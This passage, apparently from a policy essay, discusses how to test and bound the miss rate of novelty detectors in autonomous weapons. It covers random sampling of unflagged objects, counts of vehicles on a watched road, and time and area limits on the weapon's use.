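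Monitoring can quickly show that the detector is flagging more objects than it did in trials. Misses are harder to find because they raise no alarm. In the operator example, two new objects were among the 893 that the detector did not flag. If analysts check 100 of the 893 at random, they have about a 21 percent chance of finding at least one of the two.

A detector's test results may be a poor guide to how the weapon performs in use. CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. In *Testing the Limits*, a broader criticism of AI tools that help staff choose targets, Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests should cover the whole workflow, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of work, and that states should prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. For a novelty detector, this would mean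 testing what crews do with its warnings as well as how many new objects it flags.

### Objects that nobody foresaw

The main objection to such a case is that testers cannot sample objects they have not thought of. An independent team widens the range of types tested, but it draws on the same general knowledge as everyone else. A bound on the miss rate for 59 known types does not apply to a type that an enemy builds next year.

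The usual reply is to limit where and when the weapon operates. The 2012 directive required a time limit, and Scharre points out that the 2023 version added a geographic one. Such limits reduce π, and testers can estimate π without knowing what the unforeseen objects look like. Suppose observers watch 3,000 vehicles on a road and identify every one as a listed type. The formula then gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent for the share of vehicles that are of unlisted types, so even a detector that misses all of them would miss at most about one vehicle in 1,000.

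A time limit also reduces the number of vehicles the weapon examines. If 0.1 percent of vehicles are of an unlisted type, a munition that examines 100 vehicles has about a 10 percent chance of encountering at least one of that type, compared with 63 percent for a munition that examines 1,000.

The count on the road can be wrong or out of date. Observers may make the same mistake as the classifier and record a converted ambulance as a personnel carrier. The traffic may also change once fighting starts. Ambulances drive to places where people have been hurt, so the first strike can itself raise π, and an opponent can send new equipment down the road. The count therefore needs repeating shortly before the weapon is used and again after each strike.

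Tight limits also reduce a weapon's military value. A munition confined to one watched road cannot search for a missile launcher that leaves the road. A ship defending itself far from airliner routes loses less from such limits, because it needs to engage only objects that approach it.

An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its own position, and jamming of satellite navigation can prevent that. A time limit needs only a clock, so it is easier to guarantee.
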